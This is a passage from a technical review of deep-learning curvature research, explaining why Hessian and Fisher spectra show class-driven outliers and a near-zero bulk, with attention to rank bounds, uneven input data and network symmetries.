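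Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, extended the account to the rest of the spectrum of G. The mean of all the vectors produces the largest outlier, and the differences between class means produce the next C − 1. The cross-class means produce a small separate group of eigenvalues, or "mini-bulk", and the spread of the vectors around those means produces the main bulk. For ten classes, subtracting the ten class means from the 90 cross-class means leaves at most 80 independent directions. Papyan marks 80 eigenvalues for the mini-bulk in the plots, although the paper's general description gives C(C − 1), or 90.

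Papyan tested this with "knockouts", subtracting one part from G and recomputing the spectrum. In a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, removing the class means eliminated the outliers, and removing each of the other two parts eliminated the matching bulk. The mini-bulk was visible only on a logarithmic scale, and in this run it lay below the main bulk, although the paper's schematic puts it above. The evidence that the class means produce the outliers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the mini-bulk is a second tier of large eigenvalues.

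Knockouts show which part of G contains the outliers. They do not explain why different images produce such similar gradients in the first place.

### A model with almost no structure

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured this similarity directly. They computed the cosine of the angle between pairs of gradients of a network's outputs, taken on many inputs. Gradients of the same output pointed in similar directions for inputs of any class, and slightly more so for inputs of that output's class. Gradients of different outputs were almost at right angles. Both patterns appeared before and after training, in several architectures and datasets.

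They then built a simple model in which each output k has a mean gradient c_k, and the gradient on any particular input is c_k plus random noise. The outputs are also random, and the model leaves out R. With ten classes, 300 examples and 1,000 weights, they set the noise so that two gradients of the same output had a cosine similarity of 0.67, as in real networks. About two-thirds of the sum of G's eigenvalues then comes from nine directions, and noise spread over 1,000 directions accounts for the rest. The spectrum has a bulk and nine clear outliers, even though the model contains no images or layers.

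There are nine outliers rather than ten because adding the same number to every output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so A gives zero for that change. Fort and Ganguli add that C outliers appear if the mean gradients have different lengths, but they show no data for this. Their formula does not support it either, since the contribution of the mean gradients has rank at most C − 1 whatever their lengths. A further outlier is possible if the mean gradient of an output depends on the class of the input, as it does in Papyan's account. This may be why some experiments find C outliers and others find C − 1, such as the nine in *Hessian Surgery* for a ten-class problem. Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class per token, so the same mechanism could explain why Meterez and colleagues found about as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in their model's vocabulary.

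The model also explains why the largest eigenvalue can rise and then fall during training. The mean gradients grow longer, which raises the eigenvalue, while the predictions become more confident, which shrinks A and so lowers it. The model reproduces the loss gradient's tendency to lie mostly in the outlier directions, but it assumes that gradients are similar without deriving it.

### Wide networks with random weights

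Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, derived the similarity for very wide networks with random weights and random Gaussian inputs. Take one output and squared error, so that F = G, and let N be the number of examples. The matrix J now has one row for each example, containing the gradient of the output on that example, and

F = JᵀJ/N

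This matrix is p × p. The "dual" matrix JJᵀ/N is only N × N, and it has the same non-zero eigenvalues. To see this, suppose JJᵀu/N = λu for some list u of N numbers. Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives (JᵀJ/N)(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu), so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue λ.

The entry of the dual matrix for examples s and t is the dot product of their two gradients, divided by N. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight from unit j to unit i is h_jδ_i, where h_j is the activity of unit j and δ_i is the derivative of the output with respect to the total input of unit i. One layer's share of the dot product therefore factorises into

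[Σ_j h_j(s)h_j(t)] × [Σ_i δ_i(s)δ_i(t)]

The first sum has about M terms, where M is the width of the layers, so it grows in proportion to M. The second stays about the same size, because under the usual random initialisation each δ_i shrinks as 1/√M. The dot product is Mκ₁ for an example with itself and Mκ₂ for two different examples, up to a constant that depends on the shape of the network. The overlaps κ₁ and κ₂ depend on the type of unit, the depth and the spread of the random weights, but not on M.

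The dual matrix is then M/N times a matrix with κ₁ on the diagonal and κ₂ everywhere else. Its eigenvalues can be read off directly. A list of N ones is an eigenvector, because every row has the same sum, and its eigenvalue is

λ_max = (M/N)[κ₁ + (N − 1)κ₂]

Any nonzero vector whose entries add up to zero is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue (M/N)(κ₁ − κ₂). There are N − 1 linearly independent vectors of this kind.

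For example, let N = 100, M = 200, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.5, with the constant set to 1, so the network has M² = 40,000 weights. The top eigenvalue is 2 × (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 101. The next 99 are each 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the other 39,900 are zero. The eigenvalues add up to 200, so their mean is 0.005.

Doubling the width to 400 doubles the top eigenvalue to 202 and each of the next 99 to 2. But the number of weights rises to 160,000, so the mean falls to 0.0025. In general, the largest eigenvalue grows as the width M, while the mean falls as 1/M because the sum of the eigenvalues grows as M and the number of weights grows as M².

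The top eigenvector of F is the sum of the 100 gradients, which is Jᵀ times a vector of ones. Its eigenvalue, 101, is the squared length of the mean gradient. Gradients on different inputs overlap because the hidden units' activities overlap. With ReLU units, for instance, activities are never negative, so the activities for any two inputs have a positive dot product.

In a network with C outputs, each output has its own mean gradient, and in the wide limit these gradients are nearly orthogonal. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), a follow-up by Karakida and colleagues, shows that the C mean gradients span the top eigenspace for squared error. With a softmax, their theorem also gives C eigenvalues of order M, but these spread out instead of coinciding.

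The formula for λ_max gives a limit on the learning rate. Near a minimum with zero loss, plain gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 2/λ_max, which is about 0.02 in the example. Karakida and colleagues tested this limit by training networks with many combinations of width and learning rate. Training diverged close to the predicted limit on both artificial data and MNIST.

The growth with width is harder to find in trained networks. In the MNIST experiment of Sagun and colleagues, the top 120 eigenvalues hardly changed when the number of hidden units increased from 10 to 70, although proportional growth would have made them seven times larger. Those networks were narrow and trained, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Training with a softmax can also shrink the outliers. In one of the follow-up's experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the softmax Fisher matrix moved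 towards zero during training, while that of the squared-error matrix for the same network stayed almost unchanged.

The growth also depends on how the weights are parameterized. If each weight is an adjustable number multiplied by a constant over √M, and the Hessian is taken with respect to the adjustable numbers, λ_max no longer grows with M. The gap between the top eigenvalue and the others remains, because it depends mainly on the number of examples and the overlaps.

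### When the mean overlap vanishes

If κ₂ is zero, the formula gives the same value, (M/N)κ₁, for all N non-zero eigenvalues. In the example, all 100 would equal 2, and there would be no outlier. κ₂ is zero in networks that have no bias terms (adjustable constants added to a unit's input) and whose units are odd functions, such as tanh. Reversing the sign of the input then reverses the sign of the output for every setting of the weights, so it also reverses the gradient. If x and −x are equally likely, the gradients cancel on average. The result holds only to leading order, because Karakida and colleagues ignore smaller corrections.

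Subtracting the average output from each output has a similar effect, since it turns the second moment of the gradients into a covariance. Karakida and colleagues show that this removes the C largest eigenvalues, and that batch normalisation in the last layer includes such a subtraction. This may partly explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found smaller outliers in networks with batch normalisation, although they studied trained networks and did not test the last layer alone.

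Outliers can still appear on real data when the overall mean is zero. The inputs in this theory are pure noise with no classes, so every pair of examples has the same overlap. If gradients overlap within classes and cancel between them, the class means still produce outliers.

### Outliers that appear at a threshold

A shared direction also has to be strong enough to stand out from sampling noise. Sagun and colleagues review a theorem by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché that gives the exact condition in a simple case. Suppose the true second-moment matrix of some random vectors has one eigenvalue ℓ and all the others equal to 1. Estimate the matrix from N samples in p dimensions, and let a = p/N be at least 1. For large p and N, the estimated matrix has an outlier only if

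ℓ > 1 + √a

and the outlier then appears at ℓ[1 + a/(ℓ − 1)]. With four times as many dimensions as samples, a = 4 and the threshold is 3. Noise alone spreads the non-zero eigenvalues between 1 and 9. A true eigenvalue of 2 is lost among them, while a true eigenvalue of 10 shows up as an outlier at about 14.4.

The same effect may explain why the outliers Papyan measured were slightly larger than the values calculated from the class means. But the theorem assumes independent noise, and the noise in real gradients is not independent. Some theories of the full Hessian also assume that the eigenvalues of R follow the semicircle law, the standard distribution for a matrix of independent random entries. In a VGG11 on MNIST test images, Papyan found that the density of R's eigenvalues instead fell off as a power law, with far more large values than under the semicircle law.

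In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) proved a threshold result without assuming that the weights are independent of the data. They studied two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on Gaussian inputs, where the label depends on only a few hidden directions in the input. Some of these directions are hard to learn. For example, if the label is z², where z is the input's component along a hidden direction, then z and −z give the same label. Their contributions to the average gradient cancel, so the network learns almost nothing about the direction in a fixed number of training steps.

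The hidden direction shows up in the Hessian instead. After the first phase of training, if there are enough examples per input dimension, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk and its eigenvector partly lines up with that direction. For a network with a single unit learning z², the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per dimension, which agrees well with simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions. The theorem covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, but the claim that this eigenvalue then drives learning rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

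This outlier is negative, so training can still reduce the loss along its eigenvector. Montanari and Wang's result does not explain the large positive class outliers of a trained classifier, although they show the same threshold behaviour.

### Depth as a separate cause

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, show that a gap can appear in the Hessian's eigenvalues even when the data are perfectly balanced. They study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L layers of weights in turn, with no nonlinearity. They scale the inputs to have the same variance in every relevant direction, and choose a target that maps r input directions to r output directions with equal strength.

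The gap comes from the number of layers that can change each part of the network's overall map. The r input and r output directions in the target are called "active" here. If the weights carry only these directions, all with equal strength, then a small change in any of the L layers can alter the link between an active input and an active output, and the L contributions to the curvature add up. Only the last layer can then create a link from an active input to an unused output, and only the first layer can create one from an unused input to an active output, so the curvature for each of these links has a single contribution. No single layer can link an unused input to an unused output, so the curvature for such a link is zero.

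The r² links of the first kind have eigenvalues L times as large as the other non-zero ones. With ten inputs, ten outputs and r = 5, the Hessian has 25 large eigenvalues and 50 smaller ones, and the rest are zero. In simulations with two to seven layers, the measured ratio was close to L.

In a linear network, the gradients average to zero if the inputs do, so this gap does not come from a shared mean gradient. Depth is therefore a second cause, but a weak one, giving a factor of 2 in a two-layer network and 50 in a 50-layer one. A network would need about 62,000 layers for depth alone to match the gap in *Hessian Surgery*. Depth also produces r² large eigenvalues, whereas classifiers have close to C. Deng and colleagues accept that uneven data matter too, and their theorem shows only that a gap can arise without uneven data. Arjevani also looks for the cause in the network, but in its symmetries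 rather than its depth.

### Regression with one output

A network that predicts a single number has no classes, but it can still have many outliers. Take one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units,

f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j · x)

with the output weights a_j fixed and their squares adding up to 1. The inputs have d independent Gaussian components with variance 1, there are many examples, and the weights w_j point in random directions. The gradient with respect to w_j is a_jx if the unit is active and zero if it is not.

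About half the units are active for any input, so the gradient for w_j is ½a_jx plus a remainder that is +½a_jx or −½a_jx. The first part is linear in x and contributes one direction in weight space for each of the d input components. Moving in that direction shifts every w_j along that component by an amount proportional to a_j. The eigenvalue in each of these directions is the average of (½x_i)², which is 0.25. The mean gradient adds one more eigenvalue of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. The next largest eigenvalues are only about 1/(πd).

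With 100 input components, G therefore has 101 outliers, and the next eigenvalues are about 0.003. With 1,000 components, it has 1,001 outliers. Also training the output weights adds a much larger eigenvalue that grows with the network's width, as in the theory of Karakida and colleagues. The number of outliers in this network depends on how many input directions affect the gradients in the same way across most units, and the match between the number of outliers and the number of classes is specific to classification.

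## Do surplus parameters and uneven data explain the near-zero eigenvalues?

A network often has far more weights than its training data can determine, so many directions in weight space may have no effect on the training predictions, which would give eigenvalues of exactly zero. Sagun and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to explain part of the bulk. A second explanation is that the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and very little in most others, which leads to eigenvalues that are small but positive.

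### Counting examples

The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. Each example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton matrix G, JᵀAJ, has rank at most C, because J has one row for each of the C outputs. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so with N examples

rank(G) ≤ NC

and at least p − NC of the p eigenvalues are exactly zero. Take 28 million weights, the size of Papyan's VGG11, with 50,000 images and 10 classes. NC is then 500,000, so at least 27.5 million eigenvalues, or 98.2%, are zero. With a softmax, A has rank at most C − 1, which lowers the limit to 450,000 and raises the share of zeros to 98.4%. The argument needs no assumption about the architecture.

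It does not limit the rank of the residual term R, because the second derivatives of a single output can form a matrix of very high rank. With squared error and a perfect fit, R is zero, so every zero eigenvalue of G is also a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian H. With cross-entropy, if a two-class network gives the right label a probability of 1 − ε, the errors that weight R have size ε, and the entries of A are also about ε. G and R therefore both shrink as the fit improves, and a close fit alone does not make R small relative to G. Papyan found that R supplied most of the bulk on the training images, so many of the 27.5 million zero eigenvalues of G probably correspond to small non-zero eigenvalues of H.

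### Counting units

Other bounds depend on the number of units in the network instead of the number of examples. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that the rank of the full Hessian is at most 4C times the combined number of neurons and inputs, where C is the number of classes. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 million weights, Granziol counts 13,416 neurons and 1,024 inputs. With ten classes, the bound allows 577,600 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 96.4% of the eigenvalues must be zero. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, which would lower the figure to 95.9%.

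The derivation writes each output as a sum over paths through the network and assumes that the loss is low. It then treats each product of weights as contributing a rank-one matrix, which leaves out the residual term. Granziol's example is a network with three weights and the loss exp(w₁w₂w₃) when the input is 1. With all three weights equal to 1, the matrix in the paper has e in every position and rank one. Differentiating in full gives e on the diagonal and 2e elsewhere, with eigenvalues 5e, −e and −e, so the rank is three. Granziol also found that the bound largely held when compared with Lanczos estimates, but counted all the eigenvalues represented by the Ritz value nearest zero as exactly zero.

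Singh and colleagues have a firmer result for deep linear networks. The layers of such a network multiply into a single matrix with C rows and one column for each of the d inputs, so the outputs depend on the weights only through Cd numbers. Let r be the rank of the input covariance (the average of xxᵀ), and let q be the smallest of r, C and the widths of the hidden layers. Then

rank(G) = q(r + C − q)

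which equals Cr if no hidden layer is a bottleneck. For the full Hessian with r = d, the number of zero eigenvalues is

Σᵢ (Mᵢ − q)(Mᵢ₊₁ − q)

where M₀ is the number of inputs, M₁, M₂ and so on are the hidden widths, and the last M is C. Singh and colleagues proved a slightly weaker bound, and found that this formula held exactly in their experiments.

With 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs, the network has 1.11 million weights. The formula gives 1,069,200 zero eigenvalues and 40,800 non-zero ones. G has only 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and only these remain at a minimum where R vanishes. The number of examples affects the formula's counts only through r, which stops growing once the inputs span all 100 dimensions. In a test on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 64 inputs, the measured rank matched the formula at every sample size.

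These results assume that every unit is linear and that each weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. Random initialisation almost always meets the rank condition, and the bounds would still hold if a matrix lost rank during training. The linearity assumption matters more. In a tanh network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, Singh and colleagues found many tiny eigenvalues where the linear formula predicts zeros. In a ReLU network with the same hidden layers, they reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002% using only as many eigenvectors as the formula allows. The formula therefore predicts well how many eigenvalues are tiny, but is wrong that they are exactly zero.

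Singh and colleagues could prove much less about exact zeros in ReLU networks. If the network has one hidden layer, every hidden unit is active on some inputs, and the data meet a mild condition, then the Hessian at a fitted minimum has at least one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit. For 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs, that guarantees at least 1,000 zeros among 110,000 eigenvalues, whereas a linear network of the same shape would have 109,000.

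### When examples outnumber weights

Arjevani objects that the bulk persists even when the examples far outnumber the weights, whereas enough data should remove it if a shortage of data were the cause. It also persists in the Hessian of the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution. N is then in effect infinite, so the sample count gives no bound. Arjevani adds that large null spaces occur even where R is not negligible, which an argument about G cannot explain.

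Earlier measurements support the objection. The ResNet-32 that Ghorbani and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 460,000 weights. With 50,000 images and ten classes, G can have rank 450,000, so the rank bound guarantees only 10,000 zeros, or about 2% of the spectrum. Yet more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. The small MNIST networks of Sagun, Bottou and LeCun had at most 7,960 weights, and their 1,000 images allow a rank of 9,000, so the bound guaranteed no zeros. Most of their eigenvalues still lay at or near zero. The rank bound holds, but something else must produce most of the bulk in these networks.

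Surplus weights can still cause near-zero eigenvalues if "surplus" means more weights than the function needs, rather than more than the data can determine. Arjevani studies minima of a ReLU network with d Gaussian inputs, two hidden layers of d units and one output, where all the weights into the second hidden layer are positive. The units in that layer receive only non-negative signals, so they never switch off, and the last two layers act as one linear map. With d = 10, the network has 231 weights, but near such a minimum its function depends on only 111 numbers. The Hessian of the expected loss therefore has at least 120 zero eigenvalues, just over half the total, and more data cannot remove them.

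If the biases of the second hidden layer are positive too, at least 90 eigenvalues are zero at almost every point, even where the gradient is not zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth unit of similar shape, removes these 90 zeros, because a smooth unit is never exactly linear over a range of inputs. Redundancies that come from symmetries of the network are harder to remove.

Singh and Hofmann, in *Closed form of the Hessian Spectrum for some Neural Networks*, solve a case in which the number of eigenvalues in the bulk doesn't depend on the number of examples. A linear network with one input, m hidden units and one output computes f(x) = (w · v)x, where v and w are the weights of its two layers. With squared error, G is the average of x² times ggᵀ, where g lists v and then w, so G has rank one. Let ρ be the average product of the error f(x) − y and the input x. R is ρ times the matrix that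 swaps the two halves of a vector, so its eigenvalues are ρ and −ρ, each repeated m times. Adding the rank-one matrix G to R can shift only one copy of each, so H has the eigenvalues ρ and −ρ at least m − 1 times each.

With 1,000 hidden units, 1,998 of the 2,000 eigenvalues are ρ or −ρ, however many training examples there are. If the weights are not all zero, the gradient is zero only when ρ = 0, even if label noise makes a perfect fit impossible. Shortly before training reaches ρ = 0, the bulk consists of small eigenvalues of both signs. In this network, a bulk that is near zero but not exactly zero indicates that training has not finished.

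### Uneven inputs

A linear model with two weights shows how the data can produce small eigenvalues. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the loss is half the squared error, and the inputs are independent with mean zero. The Hessian is then the average of xxᵀ. If the standard deviations of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0.01, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.0001. More examples make the estimate of the second eigenvalue more accurate but do not make the eigenvalue larger. It is exactly zero only if x₂ never varies.

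Images are uneven in this way because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the overall brightness of a region varies much more from image to image than the fine differences between adjacent pixels do. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix (the average of xxᵀ) drop sharply at first, and that the many small ones that follow are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very wide range. They call such a spectrum "sloppy", a term from the study of models in physics and biology, and argue that the Hessian and the Fisher matrix inherit it.

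The inheritance is easiest to see in logistic regression, which applies a softmax directly to a linear function of the inputs. R is zero because the scores are linear in the weights. No eigenvalue of A exceeds ½, so each eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix caps C of the Hessian's eigenvalues at half its value. Granziol trained such a model with 7,850 weights on 45,000 MNIST images. With no penalty on the weights, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was 12.26 and the mean was 0.0132, about 930 times smaller. The spectrum is very uneven even though the model has no hidden layers and fewer weights than examples.

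For deep networks, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. Let W₀ to W_L be the weight matrices, ‖W‖ the most that W can stretch a vector, and a the steepest slope of a unit, which is 1 for ReLU. The units must output zero when their input is zero, and the network has no biases. For cross-entropy,

tr(F) and tr(G) ≤ C a^(2L) × (average of ‖x‖²) × Πⱼ‖Wⱼ‖² × Σⱼ 1/‖Wⱼ‖²

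The proof starts by bounding the trace of G. No eigenvalue of A exceeds 1, so the trace is at most the average squared length of the output gradients, summed over the outputs. The gradient for one layer's weights is the product of the signal entering the layer and the derivative coming back from the output. Crossing a layer multiplies the length of either one by at most a‖W‖. The bound on the squared gradient for layer j therefore contains the ‖W‖² of every layer except j, and summing these bounds over the layers gives the formula.

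The bound gives little information about the shape of the spectrum, because the average of ‖x‖² is the trace of the input correlation matrix, which is the same whether the inputs vary in one direction or equally in all of them. In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, a thesis that reworks the 2022 paper, Mao (2025) also notes that the bound is very loose for a trained network, because confident predictions make A nearly zero.

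A second result in the thesis does involve the shape. It concerns the outer product of the gradient of one output with respect to one layer's weights, averaged over the examples. Up to a constant, the eigenvalues of this matrix are no larger than those of the correlation matrix of the layer's incoming signals, each repeated once for every unit that the layer feeds. In the first layer, the incoming signals are the inputs. The repetition makes the guaranteed decline slow. If the input eigenvalues halve every ten ranks and the layer feeds 600 units, the theorem guarantees a halving only every 6,000 ranks. Mao observed that uneven inputs also produce uneven signals in later layers, but could prove this only in special cases.

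The measurements show similarities beyond those the theorems prove. In a ten-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Mao found that the largest 3,000 or so eigenvalues of the inputs, the hidden activities, the output gradients, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian all fell at similar rates on a logarithmic scale. In a network that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, the Hessian eigenvalues again followed those of the inputs, but the Fisher eigenvalues fell at a quite different rate.

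### Testing the data explanation

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data whose unevenness they could control. The inputs had 200 independent Gaussian components, with the variance of component i proportional to exp(−ci). The first component has 1.2 times the variance of the last at c = 0.001, and more than 400 million times at c = 0.1. A randomly initialised "teacher" network assigned each input one of ten labels, and "student" networks then trained on 50,000 examples until they fitted the examples perfectly.

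With the uneven inputs, the Hessian and Fisher eigenvalues declined by about three orders of magnitude. With the nearly even inputs, they dropped sharply after about the first 100 and then stayed level. Uneven inputs therefore cause the steady decline in the tail, but even without them, a large group of eigenvalues can form far below the top ones. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets may also have differed in total variance. According to Mao's thesis, the total variance was about the same in all of them, but the stated formula gives about 9 at c = 0.001 and 48 at c = 0.1. This difference affects the overall scale more than the contrast between a level tail and a falling one.

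The labels also affect the spectrum. Mao trained a network on MNIST after replacing 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels with random ones. With the same images, more random labels led to larger top eigenvalues and a less spread-out spectrum. This test used the empirical Fisher, which also grows when the fit is worse, so part of the change may reflect the remaining error.

Even a one-dimensional input can produce a wide spread of eigenvalues. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with power series. Suppose a model fits w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ + w₄x⁴ with squared error to inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The entry of the Hessian for powers j and k is the average of xʲ⁺ᵏ, which is 1/(j + k + 1) if j + k is even and zero otherwise. The five eigenvalues are about 1.17, 0.46, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0033. They fall because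 x² and x⁴ have similar shapes on this interval, as do x and x³, so the model can raise one coefficient and lower another with little effect on its output. With only one input dimension, the data cannot vary more in some directions than in others. The spread of eigenvalues depends on how unevenly the output responds to different combinations of weights, and the inputs are only one source of that unevenness.

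The same paper reports sloppy correlation matrices for images, text and recordings of birds. But the text features came from BERT, a trained language model, so their unevenness may be partly due to the model rather than the language.

### Exact zeros and small eigenvalues in the same network

One of the MNIST networks in Mao's thesis shows how the two explanations fit together. It has two hidden layers of 600 units and about 830,000 weights, and was trained on 55,000 images in two classes. With a softmax, each image adds at most one to the rank of G, so more than 770,000 eigenvalues of G must be exactly zero. Up to 55,000 others may be nonzero, but the rank doesn't determine their sizes.

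The uneven-data explanation applies to these non-zero eigenvalues. Mao placed a cut-off near the bend in the Hessian's spectrum and counted 2,429 eigenvalues above it. Below the cut-off, the eigenvalues shrank by a factor of e about every 2,500 ranks, or roughly a thousandfold by rank 20,000. Mao used an approximation that treats each layer separately and need not obey the rank bound, so the measurement cannot show where the exact zeros begin.

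For language models, the sample count usually doesn't explain the near-zero eigenvalues. In the 168-million-weight model that Meterez and colleagues studied, each predicted token can add up to 8,191 to the rank of G, one less than the vocabulary size. After about 20,500 predictions, the bound on the rank reaches the number of weights and no longer implies any zero eigenvalues. They used at least 10 million tokens. Uneven data is a plausible cause of the slow decline in eigenvalues they found. Any exact zeros further down the spectrum would have to come from redundancy in the network itself.

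## Do symmetries of the network explain the near-zero eigenvalues?

Redundancy in a network often takes the form of a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same whatever the weights were. In the two-weight network, for example, doubling a and halving b leaves the output abx unchanged. Symmetries do not depend on the number of examples or on how unevenly the inputs vary, so they could produce near-zero eigenvalues that those two factors do not explain.

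### From a symmetry to a zero eigenvalue

Suppose the change depends smoothly on a number α, with no change at α = 0. Let v(θ) be the direction in which the weights start to move from θ. The loss stays the same, so its slope along v is zero:

v(θ)ᵀg(θ) = 0

This holds at every θ, so the derivative of the left side with respect to θ is also zero. By the product rule,

Hv + Dᵀg = 0

where D is the matrix of first derivatives of v. At a critical point, where g is zero, only Hv = 0 remains, so v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

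In the two-weight network, multiplying a by e^α and b by e^(−α) gives v = (a, −b). At the minimum (1, 1), v is (1, −1), the zero eigenvector found earlier. At (2, 1), v is (2, −1) and g is (1, 2), so Hv = (−1, 2) and Dᵀg = (1, −2). These add to zero, but Hv is not zero.

If v is the same at every θ, D is zero, so Hv = 0 everywhere. For example, adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the softmax output, so neither does adding the same amount to all the weights leaving one unit in the last hidden layer. Arjevani notes that with cross-entropy this gives at least one zero eigenvalue per unit in that layer, whether or not θ is a critical point.

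Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. But a swap is discrete, so it has no initial direction v and the argument does not apply. For example, the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)² stays the same when w₁ and w₂ are swapped. The swap maps the minimum at (1, 2) to the one at (2, 1), and the Hessian at each has eigenvalues of about 13.7 and 0.29, neither of which is zero.

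ReLU networks have few exact continuous symmetries. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, which gives one symmetry per hidden unit. The softmax adds one symmetry for each unit in the last hidden layer, because adding the same number to all of that unit's outgoing weights doesn't change the class probabilities. The classifier with 410,880 weights that Kühn and Rosenow trained has 256 hidden units, 128 of them in the last hidden layer, so these symmetries give 384 zero eigenvalues at a critical point, less than 0.1% of the total.

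### The two-layer linear network

A linear network has many more symmetries. Take N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, so that f(x) = W₂W₁x and there are N² + NC weights. For any invertible N × N matrix M,

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁

so inserting M and its inverse between the layers leaves the function unchanged. To make the change gradual, let M = exp(αA), where A is any N × N matrix. For small α, M is about I + αA and its inverse is about I − αA, so the weights start to move in the direction (AW₁, −W₂A). A has N² free entries, and if W₁ is invertible, independent choices of A give independent directions. At a minimum where the network fits perfectly, the Hessian therefore has at least N² zero eigenvalues.

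The other NC eigenvalues are positive if the inputs vary in every direction and the weight matrices have full rank, according to the rank formula of Singh and colleagues. With N = 20 and C = 3, the network has 460 weights, and its Hessian has 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 positive ones. Twenty of the zeros come from diagonal choices of A, which rescale single hidden units. The other 380 come from choices of A that mix different hidden units.

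Kühn and Rosenow also give the eigenvectors, choosing the matrices A so that the N² directions are orthogonal. If the weights have lower rank, there are more zero eigenvalues. The ten-input, ten-output example based on the work of Deng and colleagues has 75 non-zero eigenvalues instead of 100, because its weights have rank five.

### From linear units to ReLU

Most of these symmetries fail in a nonlinear network, because the next layer can't generally undo a matrix that mixes the hidden units' inputs before the ReLU. Kühn and Rosenow track how the zero eigenvalues change as the nonlinearity grows. They use the leaky ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and (1 − ε)z when it is negative, so the network is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU network at ε = 1. A "teacher" network supplies the targets, and they compute the Hessian for a "student" with the same weights. The student fits perfectly,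 so the residual term R vanishes and H = G. Their example has Gaussian inputs, N = 20 and C = 3.

The leaky ReLU's output is equal to

(1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|

so the network's output combines the outputs of a linear network and a network with absolute-value units, both with the same weights. Let v be one of the 400 symmetry directions. The linear part does not change along v to first order, which leaves

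Jv = (ε/2)J_abs v

where J_abs is the matrix of first derivatives for the absolute-value network. The curvature vᵀGv is proportional to the average squared length of Jv, and therefore to ε². Halving ε divides the curvature by four.

In the simulation, almost all the bulk eigenvalues grew as ε² from the linear network to the ReLU network. The 20 rescaling eigenvalues stayed at zero, and three others, the outliers caused by the mean gradient of each output, departed from this scaling near ε = 0.5 and joined the large eigenvalues. The rest followed ε² so closely that their eigenvectors must have stayed almost entirely within the symmetry directions. Any tilt towards the steep directions would have lowered the eigenvalues by an amount of order ε⁴. Kühn and Rosenow call these eigenvectors "pseudo-Goldstone modes", a physics term for the low-energy motions that remain when a continuous symmetry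 is slightly broken.

The ε² law does not explain why the bulk is near zero in a ReLU network, because ε = 1 is not small. At that point the Hessian is

H = ¼H_lin + ¼H_abs

where H_lin and H_abs are the Hessians of the linear and absolute-value networks. The cross terms cancel because x and −x are equally likely. The two matrices have the same trace, because z and |z| have equal squares and so do their slopes. H_lin puts its whole trace into 60 steep directions. In the 400 symmetry directions, only H_abs contributes, and it adds at most the same total, spread over the 380 that are not rescalings. It follows that the 60 largest eigenvalues are on average at least 380/60, or about six, times as large as the 380 smallest non-zero ones. In general the factor is (N − 1)/C, so this argument guarantees a wide gap only when the layers are much wider than the number of outputs.

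### Comparing eigenvectors

Kühn and Rosenow also compare the eigenvectors directly by computing the squared length of each unit-length ReLU Hessian eigenvector's projection onto the linear network's symmetry directions. This overlap is 1 for a vector entirely within those directions and 0 for one perpendicular to them all. In the small example, a random vector has an average overlap of 400/460, or about 0.87, so overlaps near 1 in the bulk are weak evidence. The high-curvature eigenvectors are more informative because most of them have overlaps close to 0.

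The mean-gradient outliers are an exception. In a simplified calculation for a wide network with one output, the top eigenvector has an overlap of 0.5. A direction that is flat in the linear network can therefore contribute to the largest eigenvalue of the ReLU network. Adding a second hidden layer also weakened the pattern. The leading overlaps levelled off near 0.2, and most eigenvalues stopped scaling as ε² before ε reached 1.

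### The CIFAR-10 network

The larger test uses real images. The network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, ten outputs and no biases. It reached 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, which is normal for this simple type of network. Inputs whose variance is uneven across directions also produce small eigenvalues, so Kühn and Rosenow first whitened the images. They gave equal variance to the 100 input directions with the most variance, which hold 90% of the total, and left the other 2,972 with much less.

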